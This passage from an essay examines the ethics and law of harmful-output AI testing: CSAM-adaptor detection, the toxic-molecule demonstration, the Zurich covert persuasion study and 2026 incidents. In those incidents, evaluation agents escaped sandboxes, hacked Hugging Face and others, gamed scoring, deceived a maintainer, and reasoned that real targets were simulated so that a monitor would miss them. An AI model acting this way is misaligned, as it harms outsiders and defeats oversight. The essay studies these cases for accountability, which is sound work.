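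The adaptor's signature is (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ) / m, where h₁ is the average for the first of m noise samples, h₂ for the second, and so on. The program never turns anything into a picture. The idea is that an adaptor changes how the model handles even meaningless input, and adaptors with similar purposes change it in similar ways.

The researchers tested this on real adaptors that offenders had specialised for CSAM. They say they never possessed the adaptors or any CSAM, which stayed with organisations authorised to hold them. This is a large ethical improvement on the image test because it uses evidence of crimes that others have already committed and creates no new images.

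Gaussian probing identified all the CSAM adaptors, which Zewe reports as 100 percent accuracy. But there were only 18 of these adaptors for one image model, 34 for another and 74 for a third. A method that misses 15% of such adaptors on average would still catch all 18 about one time in twenty. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they are not claiming near-perfect detection in practice.

The method also raised false alarms, at worst classifying about 4% of ordinary adaptors as CSAM adaptors. It also flagged some adaptors made for adult pornography, though a few of those may really have been trained on images of children. If a website received 100,000 harmless adaptors in a month, a 4% error rate would mean 4,000 false accusations, and reviewers could not check them by generating images.

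An offender might also try to disguise an adaptor. The researchers tested one disguise on adaptors for adult pornography by rescaling the numbers in the file without changing what the adaptor did. Gaussian probing still worked, but a simpler method based directly on the numbers did noticeably worse. Other disguises might succeed. Searching for the inputs that gave the clearest signal might have improved Gaussian probing, but the researchers decided against it because the search might have found inputs that would make a model generate CSAM.

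The method in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, goes further by reading the adaptor file without running the model at all. An adaptor adds a grid of numbers to each of several layers in the model. A standard calculation finds the direction in which each grid pushes its layer's output most strongly, and a classifier learns to recognise what those directions have in common.

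They also avoided harmful adaptors in their experiments. Instead, they trained harmless ones on synthetic faces of children, young people and adults, and tested whether their classifier could tell which age group each adaptor had been trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.993, against 0.967 for Gaussian probing. When they hid the faces behind a secret trigger word, so that the adaptor would seem harmless in ordinary use, the score for recognising children was still 0.96.

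Suriyakumar and colleagues tested their method on adaptors that combine children with sexual content, but had few examples. Africa and colleagues had hundreds of adaptors, but none that combined the two, and they acknowledge that their method might not work on adaptors that do. Africa and colleagues also found two moderately effective ways to evade their detector and withheld the details.

Both methods examine adaptors, so developers cannot yet use either one to find out whether a new image model could produce CSAM before anyone has modified it. But Suriyakumar and colleagues cite research showing that image models can combine what they have learned about children from innocent pictures with what they have learned from adult pornography. A developer whose model has learned both should assume that it can combine them. That suspicion already justifies the fix, so the tester does not need to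 confirm it by producing the image. To check whether its filter catches the relevant requests, the developer can test the filter with the image model disconnected.

### Harmless stand-ins in biology

Biology evaluators use stand-ins as well. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions from 2024, tests knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need and excludes questions its creators considered too sensitive. A model answers by choosing a letter, so the log contains nothing dangerous even if every answer is correct. In the same year, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a plan to measure how much a model helps people with ordinary laboratory tasks, such as growing cells, that require some of the same skills as dangerous work.

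Tests that use stand-ins for harmful output can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A model may do well on multiple-choice questions and still be unable to guide a novice through weeks of failed experiments. If a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from a model that remains excellent at ordinary biology, a harmless test would overstate the danger.

A sensible biologist would therefore start with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task. If the model does badly on them, even with the best prompts and tools she can give it, it is unlikely to manage the dangerous version. If it does extremely well, the developer may decide to restrict it without further proof. She needs dangerous answers mainly when the stand-ins leave real doubt and the developer would act differently depending on the result. This would eliminate a lot of hazardous testing, but a developer that wants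 to release a very capable model widely may still insist on direct evidence before accepting that it is too dangerous.

### Why a slightly worse test may be the right one

Suppose that testers could replace the test in the worked example with one that produces no harmful output. The alternative is slightly worse at finding faults, so f is 0.18 instead of 0.2. Its benefit is 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.001 × D, or 0.00009 D, and it carries no risk of a leak. The original test has a net benefit of 0.000099 D after subtracting the harm from a possible leak. If the only aim were to get the highest calculated net benefit, testers should produce the harmful output.

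Whether the test is necessary is a separate question, and depends on whether the safer method would serve the purpose adequately. The safer method finds nine faults for every ten that the original finds, which is good enough for many purposes. People whom a leak might hurt could then reasonably ask why testers exposed them to danger to find the tenth. Saying that the test does more good than harm overall wouldn't answer them, because the safer test does too.

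The original test also has a smaller advantage over the alternative than over doing nothing. Compared with the alternative, its extra benefit is 0.00001 D and its extra expected harm is 0.000001 D, so the ratio is 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. This advantage disappears if r drops to 0.05, which is ten times the level at which the test stops being better than doing nothing. It also disappears if the chance of a leak is one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, and few companies could say with confidence which is closer to the truth.

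Most testers also could not show that f is 0.2 for one method and 0.18 for the other, given how much the choice of evaluator affected Wan and colleagues' results. The harms that the sum leaves out also count against the original test. In the image test, a real child might be wronged even if nothing leaks, and it would be odd to accept that for a difference that might be a measurement error.

This faces a serious objection. If the damage would be a million deaths, the original test saves nine more lives on average than the alternative, even after allowing for the risk of a leak. Those nine people have as strong a complaint as anyone a leak would kill, and it would be callous to tell them that the safer test was adequate.

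The objection is right that what counts as an adequate test depends on what is at stake. Missing one fault in ten may be tolerable when the fault produces insults, but not when it could help somebody start a pandemic. So necessity does not always require testers to use the method that produces no harmful output. But testers who want to produce harmful output should have to show that the difference between the methods is real and that it matters. A small advantage estimated by the people who want to run the test is not enough.

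### Forty thousand molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, uses AI to look for new medicines. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a 2021 conference about how people might misuse such technology. Fabio Urbina and three colleagues, including Sean Ekins, who runs the company, described what happened next in a 2022 commentary. Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces the commentary with his later reflections.

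The company's program normally marked down molecules it predicted would be toxic, but for the demonstration the researchers had it favour them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the program predicted would be even more toxic. These were only predictions, and producing a weapon would take much more than a list of molecules.

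The company could not remove the danger by changing its own software, because similar software was already freely available, so any benefit of the demonstration had to come from alerting people. The researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health, and wrote that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us". It had probably not occurred to many of their colleagues either. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the work a "wake-up call" for the industry. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the researchers briefed the White House's science office, and one of them, Filippa Lentzos, hoped that the work would be a "springboard for policy development".

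*A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) dismissed the "unreasonable spectre" of AI inventing chemical weapons, arguing that the world already has plenty. If that is right, the list of molecules added little to the danger, but the warning was also less valuable than the researchers who issued it thought.

The researchers probably did not need to keep 40,000 molecules to make their point. They could have had the program report how many passed the threshold and how many matched a list of known weapons, then discarded everything else. They could also have shown that the program would pursue any goal by rewarding something unpleasant but harmless, such as a bitter taste. That would have established the principle, but it probably would not have drawn enough attention to get them a meeting at the White House. Demonstrations like this are partly meant to persuade, and it is hard to say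 how much danger the need for attention justifies.

The researchers did take care over publication. They withheld details of their method, Spiez Laboratory approved the text before they submitted it, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more details. Even then, the commentary came out without anyone warning them first. As with the bird flu experiments, most of the scrutiny came after the dangerous thing existed.

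Urbina and colleagues wrote that they had gone as close as they dared and had still crossed a "grey moral boundary". They could erase the molecules, they wrote, but not the knowledge of how to produce them again. In his later slides, Ekins credits the publication with getting more people to think about misuse, but asks whether it should have happened at all. He now recommends that researchers weigh the benefits and risks before they start, and plan what they will share.

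## What is owed to outsiders whom a test harms?

Urbina and colleagues could at least erase their molecules, but testers who deceive a stranger or break into her computer can't undo what they did by deleting a file. She also never had a chance to refuse. What they owe her depends partly on how the harm came about.

### The worker and the forum

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested GPT-4 in early 2023, before OpenAI released it. The centre wanted to see whether the model could get round obstacles as a rogue program might. One obstacle was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not, and that a vision impairment made the images hard to see. The worker then solved the puzzle.

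GPT-4 could not browse the web, so a researcher carried out the steps it proposed and passed on its messages, though people often retell this as the story of a machine that lied on its own. If the researchers wanted to find out whether GPT-4 would lie, they knew the answer as soon as it wrote the reply. Sending the reply tested whether the lie would work, and they could have tested that on a volunteer. The bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller have proposed "authorised deception" for psychology experiments, in which participants agree beforehand to be misled without learning how. The worker lost very little, but had asked a sincere question and was entitled to the truth.

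A later experiment deceived far more people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview to learn how persuasive AI could be when nobody knew it was there. On this Reddit forum, people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. One account posed as a rape victim, another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model guessed the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts to help tailor the argument. The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users in April 2025.

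The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, but said the subject was too important not to study. They argued that asking for consent would have spoiled the result, that a person had checked every comment before it was posted, and that malicious groups could already do the same on a much larger scale. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. After users complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the researchers decided not to publish.

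The argument about realism has some force because people who know they are in a study may read more suspiciously. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using posts from the same forum without experimenting on its users. The researchers would have had to show that a more realistic answer was worth deceiving people who had come to discuss painful subjects in good faith. They had also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, presumably because they expected it to object otherwise.

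### The break-ins of 2026

In those two cases, researchers knew they were sending messages to real people. In 2026, AI agents attacked outsiders whom nobody had told them to attack.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had removed the filters it uses in its products to find out the most the models could do. It ran the models as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that it believed would keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped and looked for answers to the test on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and copied four private code repositories.

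*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an investigation, carried out for METR, into the agents' conduct. Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in his own summary that about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on every task in the test, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

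OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to get round the block on internet access and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and around that time a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline, made repairs, and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

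OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models broke into three organisations during tests built by a contractor, Irregular. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

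One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the invented target. Another published malicious software on a public site, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. A third model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, but stopped after identifying the target as real.

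Anthropic's first account was incomplete. Its search of 141,006 test runs missed a fourth break-in, carried out in January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July, the company had written that the model in the first case obtained credentials and access to a database. It later added that this model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

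Anthropic also revised its explanation of the models' behaviour. In July it suggested that they had reasonably mistaken the real internet for a simulation. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. When researchers edited the record of one attack to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model, Mythos 5, mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

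In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left its agents' internet connection open. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone may inspect and offer changes to. It used several invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

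Irregular was also the contractor in cases involving Meta and Google. When several laboratories use the same contractor, one faulty arrangement can endanger outsiders in all their tests.

### Permission that nobody could give

OpenAI could let agents attack its own machines, and Irregular could agree to attacks on the practice targets it had built. As in penetration testing, neither could consent for anyone else. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but that did not give it the right to break into Hugging Face's systems.

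The agents sometimes used credentials that people had carelessly left in public view, and some of the systems they entered had weak passwords. The break-ins therefore took less skill, but the owners had still not agreed to them. The maintainers of an open-source project come closer to consenting, because they invite strangers to propose changes. But agreeing to review code that may be bad does not mean agreeing to deal with a crowd of invented people.

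AISI reports that its investigation found no resulting real-world harm. That may well be right if harm means damage. But an agent lied to a maintainer and sent other people messages meant to get them to run malicious code. These people had grounds for complaint even if they lost nothing, so AISI owed them an explanation.

### Intended, foreseen and careless harm

The Zurich researchers deliberately deceived people to get a result. The researcher who passed on GPT-4's reply knew it was false. In both cases, the researchers needed to justify wronging particular people. Nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI intended the attacks of 2026, so these organizations have to answer a different charge, that they should have foreseen the danger and guarded against it.

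The charge is most serious against OpenAI. It attributed the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, but its own report describes all three in training runs in May. OpenAI pieced some of that history together only afterwards, and nobody could have predicted that the agents would choose Hugging Face. By 7 July, however, staff knew that agents in this kind of test had taken over one of the company's own services, and they could have kept the tests switched off without knowing whom the agents would attack next.

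AISI knowingly accepted a risk when it judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. By then, there was public evidence that agents might attack strangers to complete a similar exercise. AISI may have needed more than four days to review everything it was running, but it could have disconnected the agents in the meantime.

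Anthropic's case is the closest to the agent test. Neither the company nor Irregular knew that the connection was open, and a person who acts in ignorance usually has some excuse. The philosopher Holly Smith pointed out that this excuse is weaker when the ignorance results from an earlier failure to find out, which she called a "benighting act". A doctor who harms a patient with an outdated treatment may have done wrong months earlier, when she stopped reading the journals. Anthropic likewise made its mistake before the break-ins, when it relied on a description of the network that nobody had properly checked. It acknowledges that careful checks before the tests would have helped reveal the problem.

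Whatever blame an AI agent can bear for choosing to attack, its choice is a poor excuse for a tester, whose job is to find out what an untested agent will do. The testers had also removed safeguards that would have reduced the danger. OpenAI found afterwards that the instructions and software around its ordinary ChatGPT product could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Removing them is a reasonable way to measure capability, but it makes the tester responsible for providing other protections.

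### Many hands

It is harder to say which people were at fault. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government. So many officials contribute to a decision that it can be hard, even in principle, to identify anyone responsible for the result.

Thompson preferred to judge responsibility by what each person contributed, what they knew, and how free they were to act otherwise. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything, because the leader may have had little to do with the decision, and responsibility then becomes a formality. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, or everyone in it equally, because this ignores the differences between what people did. In his view, officials can't excuse themselves by saying they did not foresee a particular wrong if they should have realised that mistakes of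 that kind were likely.

Whoever designs a test is responsible for the task. In several of the 2026 cases, agents could not complete their task as intended, and both AISI and Anthropic think that impossible tasks encourage agents to look for solutions elsewhere. Irregular invented a company name that belonged to a real website, which a quick search would have shown. AISI's designers mistakenly gave some agents the impression that no solution existed within the rules, although agents in other runs misbehaved even with the right instructions.

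A contractor that supplies the practice network should know whether the network is sealed. But the laboratory decides to put a powerful model on it without the model's usual safeguards, and is better placed than the contractor to know how dangerous the model is. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its efforts to improve security had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The laboratory could have insisted on better checks, so it should bear more of the blame than the contractor.

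Individuals may have had a much smaller part. The OpenAI responders who let the test continue on 27 June made what now looks like a serious mistake, but the company says its incident response leaders had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages to one another. A different team had seen agents reach the internet in May. If the responders didn't know that, whoever should have made sure they knew is more at fault. A responder who knew the whole history and kept quiet to protect a deadline would not have that excuse.

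Anthropic writes that it follows a "blameless postmortem culture" and is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Engineers use blameless reviews because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. This is a sensible way to treat an honest engineer who misconfigured a network, but it wouldn't justify leaving outsiders with nobody to complain to. A firm that has lost its records shouldn't have to work out whether the laboratory or the contractor left the connection open. The laboratory should deal with the firm's complaint first, then agree with its contractor on how to divide responsibility.

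### What each body did next

Once testers learn that they have harmed someone, they should stop the test, tell the people affected, help repair the damage and change what they do. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all did some of this, though at different speeds.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it found out | A security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack | A search of its records, prompted by OpenAI's announcement | A security alert on 28 July |
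| Stopping | Disabled ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all use of the main model on 25 July | Stopped all cyber tests on 23 July, the day the search began | Ended every run within about an hour |
| Telling those affected | Told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Contacted the first three organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July | Told GitHub, the website hosting the open-source project, before publishing its report on 4 August |
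| Repair | Shared evidence with Hugging Face and reported software flaws to their developer | Began working with the two organisations it could reach | Worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind |

AISI was the quickest to stop. Its agents had been misbehaving for three days before the alert, but it acted within minutes of receiving it and shut down every run, including those that seemed to be going well. OpenAI told Hugging Face promptly once it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already contained the attack and reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. That was generous and probably true, but his staff had the same work to do whatever OpenAI intended.

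Anthropic deserves credit for looking for these cases, because neither of the two organisations it got in touch with in July had noticed a break-in, and they might never have found out otherwise. But the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter that the earliest case then known had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The fourth case went undetected from January to August.

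Anthropic had also identified the first three break-ins by Friday 24 July but did not notify the organisations until Monday. A company whose passwords are in someone else's files needs to be told at once so that it can change them, even if the full explanation has to wait. Other testers needed a warning too. Anthropic knew by that Friday that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, and AISI's trouble with the same model began on Saturday. A brief message to everyone testing the model without safeguards might have prevented some of that trouble.

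If testers disclose early, some of what they disclose will be wrong. Anthropic attributes its mistaken claims about what the models believed partly to its wish to publish quickly. It could have reported what the models did and addressed their beliefs later. Anthropic was right to correct the record, especially for the sake of people whose data the model had downloaded.

A laboratory whose test harms outsiders owes them more than a fix for the security flaw. Joel Feinberg described a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong, but most people think he should pay for the furniture. If someone who had to do damage owes compensation, a laboratory that did it through carelessness surely does. It should pay for the hours that an affected firm spends on investigation and repairs, and if an agent has copied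 the data of the firm's customers, it should tell them or help the firm to tell them. The laboratory also owes an apology, particularly to people whom an agent deceived, since they may have no financial loss to claim.

Anthropic has made the most detailed changes. When outside organisations test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, it asks them to keep agents off the internet by default and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model what it may and may not touch, and run a monitor that can end the test. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access and is introducing live monitoring. OpenAI has tightened its network controls and is increasing its monitoring of agents' reasoning. These precautions are sensible, and most were available before July.

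### Who investigates

Outsiders have good reason to want someone other than the tester to establish what happened. Wijk and colleagues spent six days in total working at OpenAI's offices. They state that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI defined the incident period as 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings of May and June, the best evidence on whether the company was negligent. OpenAI did describe those warnings in its own report, and says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

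Anthropic's agreement with METR gives it an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins, and interviews in which employees may share confidential information. In October 2026 the company went further and gave six METR employees access much like that of its own risk staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR may publish on incidents there without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. In November METR published a report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the break-ins.

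METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with the power to run the models and examine their training data. So far it has needed the companies' agreement to get access. Plane crash investigators don't need the airline's permission, and the owner of a hacked server has a similar interest in an inquiry that the laboratory can't narrow or refuse.

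### The case for carrying on

None of these bodies proposes to give up testing, and they have a good argument. As with the biology test, a ban could put outsiders in more danger, because a developer that did not know how well its model could hack would have to guess what safeguards to add. Governments want the same information. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities within weeks of the break-ins (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

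The incidents also showed how severe misalignment, a model's readiness to act against what its developers want, can be. Anthropic says its usual checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot".

However, AISI goes a little too far when it describes its incident as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover by "surfacing it in a controlled evaluation". The agents were acting on the live internet, and AISI itself says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped them from succeeding. If a garage discovers that a car's brakes are faulty by rolling it into a neighbour's wall, it has learned something useful, but it wasn't testing the brakes and it still has to pay for the wall. Similarly, the value of AISI's discovery does not show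 that the test was acceptable when it began.

Testers can measure most hacking skills on a closed network. The best reason to use real targets is that an agent may behave differently when it treats its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that the agent could win only by breaking the rules. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but in Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, they did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. So it is hard to know what they would do to a real stranger.

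Testers can use real targets whose owners have agreed to the test. A company could volunteer a live server, and paid recruits could act as the maintainers of a real software project after agreeing that some of their correspondents might be fake. This would be slower and more expensive than giving an agent the whole internet, but the tester would take on the delay and expense instead of risking harm to whoever the agent happened to find.

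Precautions will sometimes fail too, so any test of a capable agent will carry some risk to outsiders. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents, but that a different monitor, which reads an agent's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led it to classify the events as not real. The owner of a small firm could reasonably accept the remaining risk if the testers had checked the network, were watching the agent and had promised to pay for any damage, but she would have no reason to accept a test that its operators had restarted two days after finding that agents had taken over one of the operators' own systems.

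## What does the law let testers do?

The researcher in the agent test may wrong the owner of a hacked server without committing a crime. The basic hacking offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised, and she thought her agent was attacking practice machines. In the image test, making the picture is itself the crime, so the tester could go to prison even if they only want to protect children and the picture shows nobody real.

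In Britain, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs however they were made. The Act gives a defence to anyone who proves that making the image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A tester could plausibly claim this, but would have to explain why a method that produces no image, such as Gaussian probing, was not enough. The tester would learn only at trial whether the court agreed. In a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson said that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they tested for child sexual abuse material. Most companies have therefore relied on "indirect and imperfect methods", according to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

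### The offence concerning image-generators

The older law covered abuse images but not the tools used to make them, such as image models that offenders adapt for this purpose and sometimes sell. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) mentions a web page that linked to models imitating 128 named victims.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", where CSA stands for child sexual abuse. The term covers programs, electronic files and online services, so it would include adaptors. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and if a company commits the offence, a director who agreed to it can be guilty too. The section had not yet come into force in late August 2026.

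The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who optimise models for abuse. That seems right for a company that trains a general image model, even if someone could misuse it. It is less reassuring for a red-teamer, who may need to do what offenders do. If she trains an adaptor to test how easily someone could make her employer's model generate abuse images, she has arguably adapted a thing for making such images, whatever she plans to do with it.

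Someone charged with possessing a generator has a defence if they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no reason to suspect what it was. Neither defence helps a tester who made or obtained the generator on purpose. She would have to prove one of three other defences.

| Who can use the defence | What they must prove |
|---|---|
| Anyone | They acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings |
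| Members of MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, the UK's intelligence agencies | They acted for the purposes of the agency's functions |
| Members and staff of Ofcom, and people it engages or who assist it | They acted for the purposes of Ofcom's online safety work |

An intelligence officer would still need the right purpose, so one who built a generator out of curiosity would have no defence. A red-teamer at a private company would have to rely on the defence about crime. That defence is slightly more generous than the one in the 1978 Act, because she would not have to prove that what she did was necessary. But it covers only the generator. If she runs it and a picture appears, she has made an image, and the stricter test in the 1978 Act applies.

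### The testing defence

Section 111 of the 2026 Act offers a different solution, which is to settle the matter before the test. It lets the Secretary of State, meaning a senior government minister, create a defence for people whom the minister has authorised to test technology. The test must aim to find out whether someone made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material, or whether it could be used to create any. A tester gets this protection only after several steps:

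1. The minister drafts regulations, and consults the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters that their own legislatures could decide.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the draft.
3. The minister authorises a particular tester, usually with conditions.
4. The tester carries out the activities that the authorisation covers.

Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives the minister this power. It gave no new protection to testers who generate images.

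The government's first version of the power covered child sexual abuse image-generators. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that a wider version would also cover advice on grooming children, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Regulations could therefore protect someone who tests whether a chatbot will give grooming advice, as well as someone who tests an image model.

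Section 112 lists the offences to which the defence can apply. Oddly, the list omits the offence, in section 99 of the same Act, of making or supplying a tool for generating intimate images of people. A researcher who turned a model into a "nudifying" tool to study it would have to show that she was preventing crime, or that she had taken all reasonable steps to stop anyone using the tool on people without their consent. The minister can add the offence to the list by regulations.

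The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought another offence on the list into force on 6 February 2026: creating, or asking someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult. Testers can deal with this offence more easily because they can use photographs of adults who have consented to the test. A child cannot consent, and a parent should not be able to consent on the child's behalf.

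### Conditions that Parliament has not written

Section 111 leaves the conditions for testing to regulations, which can set them or let the minister do so. The minister may also be able to charge a fee for an authorisation, and suspend or withdraw it. AISI says it will help the Home Office consult experts on how to prevent leaks, limit what testers do and protect their wellbeing.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes quickly and that the conditions will be technical. Some will be, such as rules on how to encrypt a disk. But how many abuse images a tester may create, and whether they must first try a method that creates none, are moral questions, and Parliament accepted the principle of authorised testing without answering them. Members can still reject the regulations, but they cannot normally amend them.

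Regulations may create offences for breaking a condition, but only ones punishable with a fine. A fine would be far too lenient for a tester who took images home, since anyone else who had them could go to prison. The regulations could avoid this by withdrawing the defence from a tester who goes outside the authorisation, and keeping fines for lesser failures such as a late report.

Parliament will have no vote on who becomes an authorised tester, a decision the memorandum calls "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". Under the 2021 covert sources Act, officials must tell an independent overseer about each authorisation. Section 111 doesn't require the minister to do this, although regulations might add the requirement.

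The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records a similar worry from a parliamentary committee, which noted that Scotland could have created its own testing defence and asked why a minister in London should hold the power. Both governments answered that a single decision-maker would be quicker and more consistent. The committee pointed out that two legislatures can achieve consistency by coordinating, and that its own parliament would have no formal means of scrutinising the regulations. A tester who claims public authorisation relies on this sort of scrutiny, so its limits weaken the claim.

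Parliament could have allowed testing more simply, by giving testers a legal defence instead of requiring permission in advance. From 6 November 2026, The Indian Express reports, it is an offence in England and Wales to possess certain pornographic images of strangulation, but anyone with a legitimate reason for having them has a defence. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, which could apply to the records from the biology test, similarly protects people with a reasonable excuse for holding information useful to terrorists, and gives journalism and academic research as examples. With such a defence, testers wouldn't have to apply to a minister, but they couldn't be certain they were protected until a court decided. The UK government was probably right to prefer advance permission for child abuse images, because an offender can invent a research project after his arrest but would find it much harder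 to get one approved beforehand.

### The United States

US federal law forbids producing or possessing sexually explicit images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, or that are made by altering a picture of an identifiable child. Someone who possesses fewer than three such images has a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This defence helps people who come across an image by accident, but it doesn't protect a tester who sets out to produce one.

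In 2004, Dean Boland, an American lawyer working as an expert witness, did something similar to the image test. To show courts how hard it is to tell real abuse images from fake ones, he took innocent stock photographs of two girls and edited them into sexual scenes. Although he had a professional role, a serious purpose and a small audience, a federal appeals court upheld an award of $300,000 to the girls in *Doe v. Boland* (2012).

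The court's reasoning is close to the argument from necessity. Boland could have made his point by combining innocent pictures into another innocent picture, or by using adults. The girls also suffered the kind of wrong that the law exists to prevent, even though he made the images for use in court rather than for a website. An AI tester might have a stronger claim of necessity than Boland, because an innocent edited picture cannot show whether a new model will produce abuse images. But if the model's output resembled an identifiable child, that child would have much the same complaint as the two girls.

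Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer and researcher at Stanford University, has argued that Congress should give good-faith red-teamers a safe harbour, meaning protection from prosecution or lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. Without one, a law meant to protect children discourages developers from testing whether their models endanger children, while offenders, who are already breaking the law, can try whatever prompts they like. Researchers in Edinburgh who studied UK law enforcement make the related point that legal risk leaves a gap between what testers try and what offenders do.

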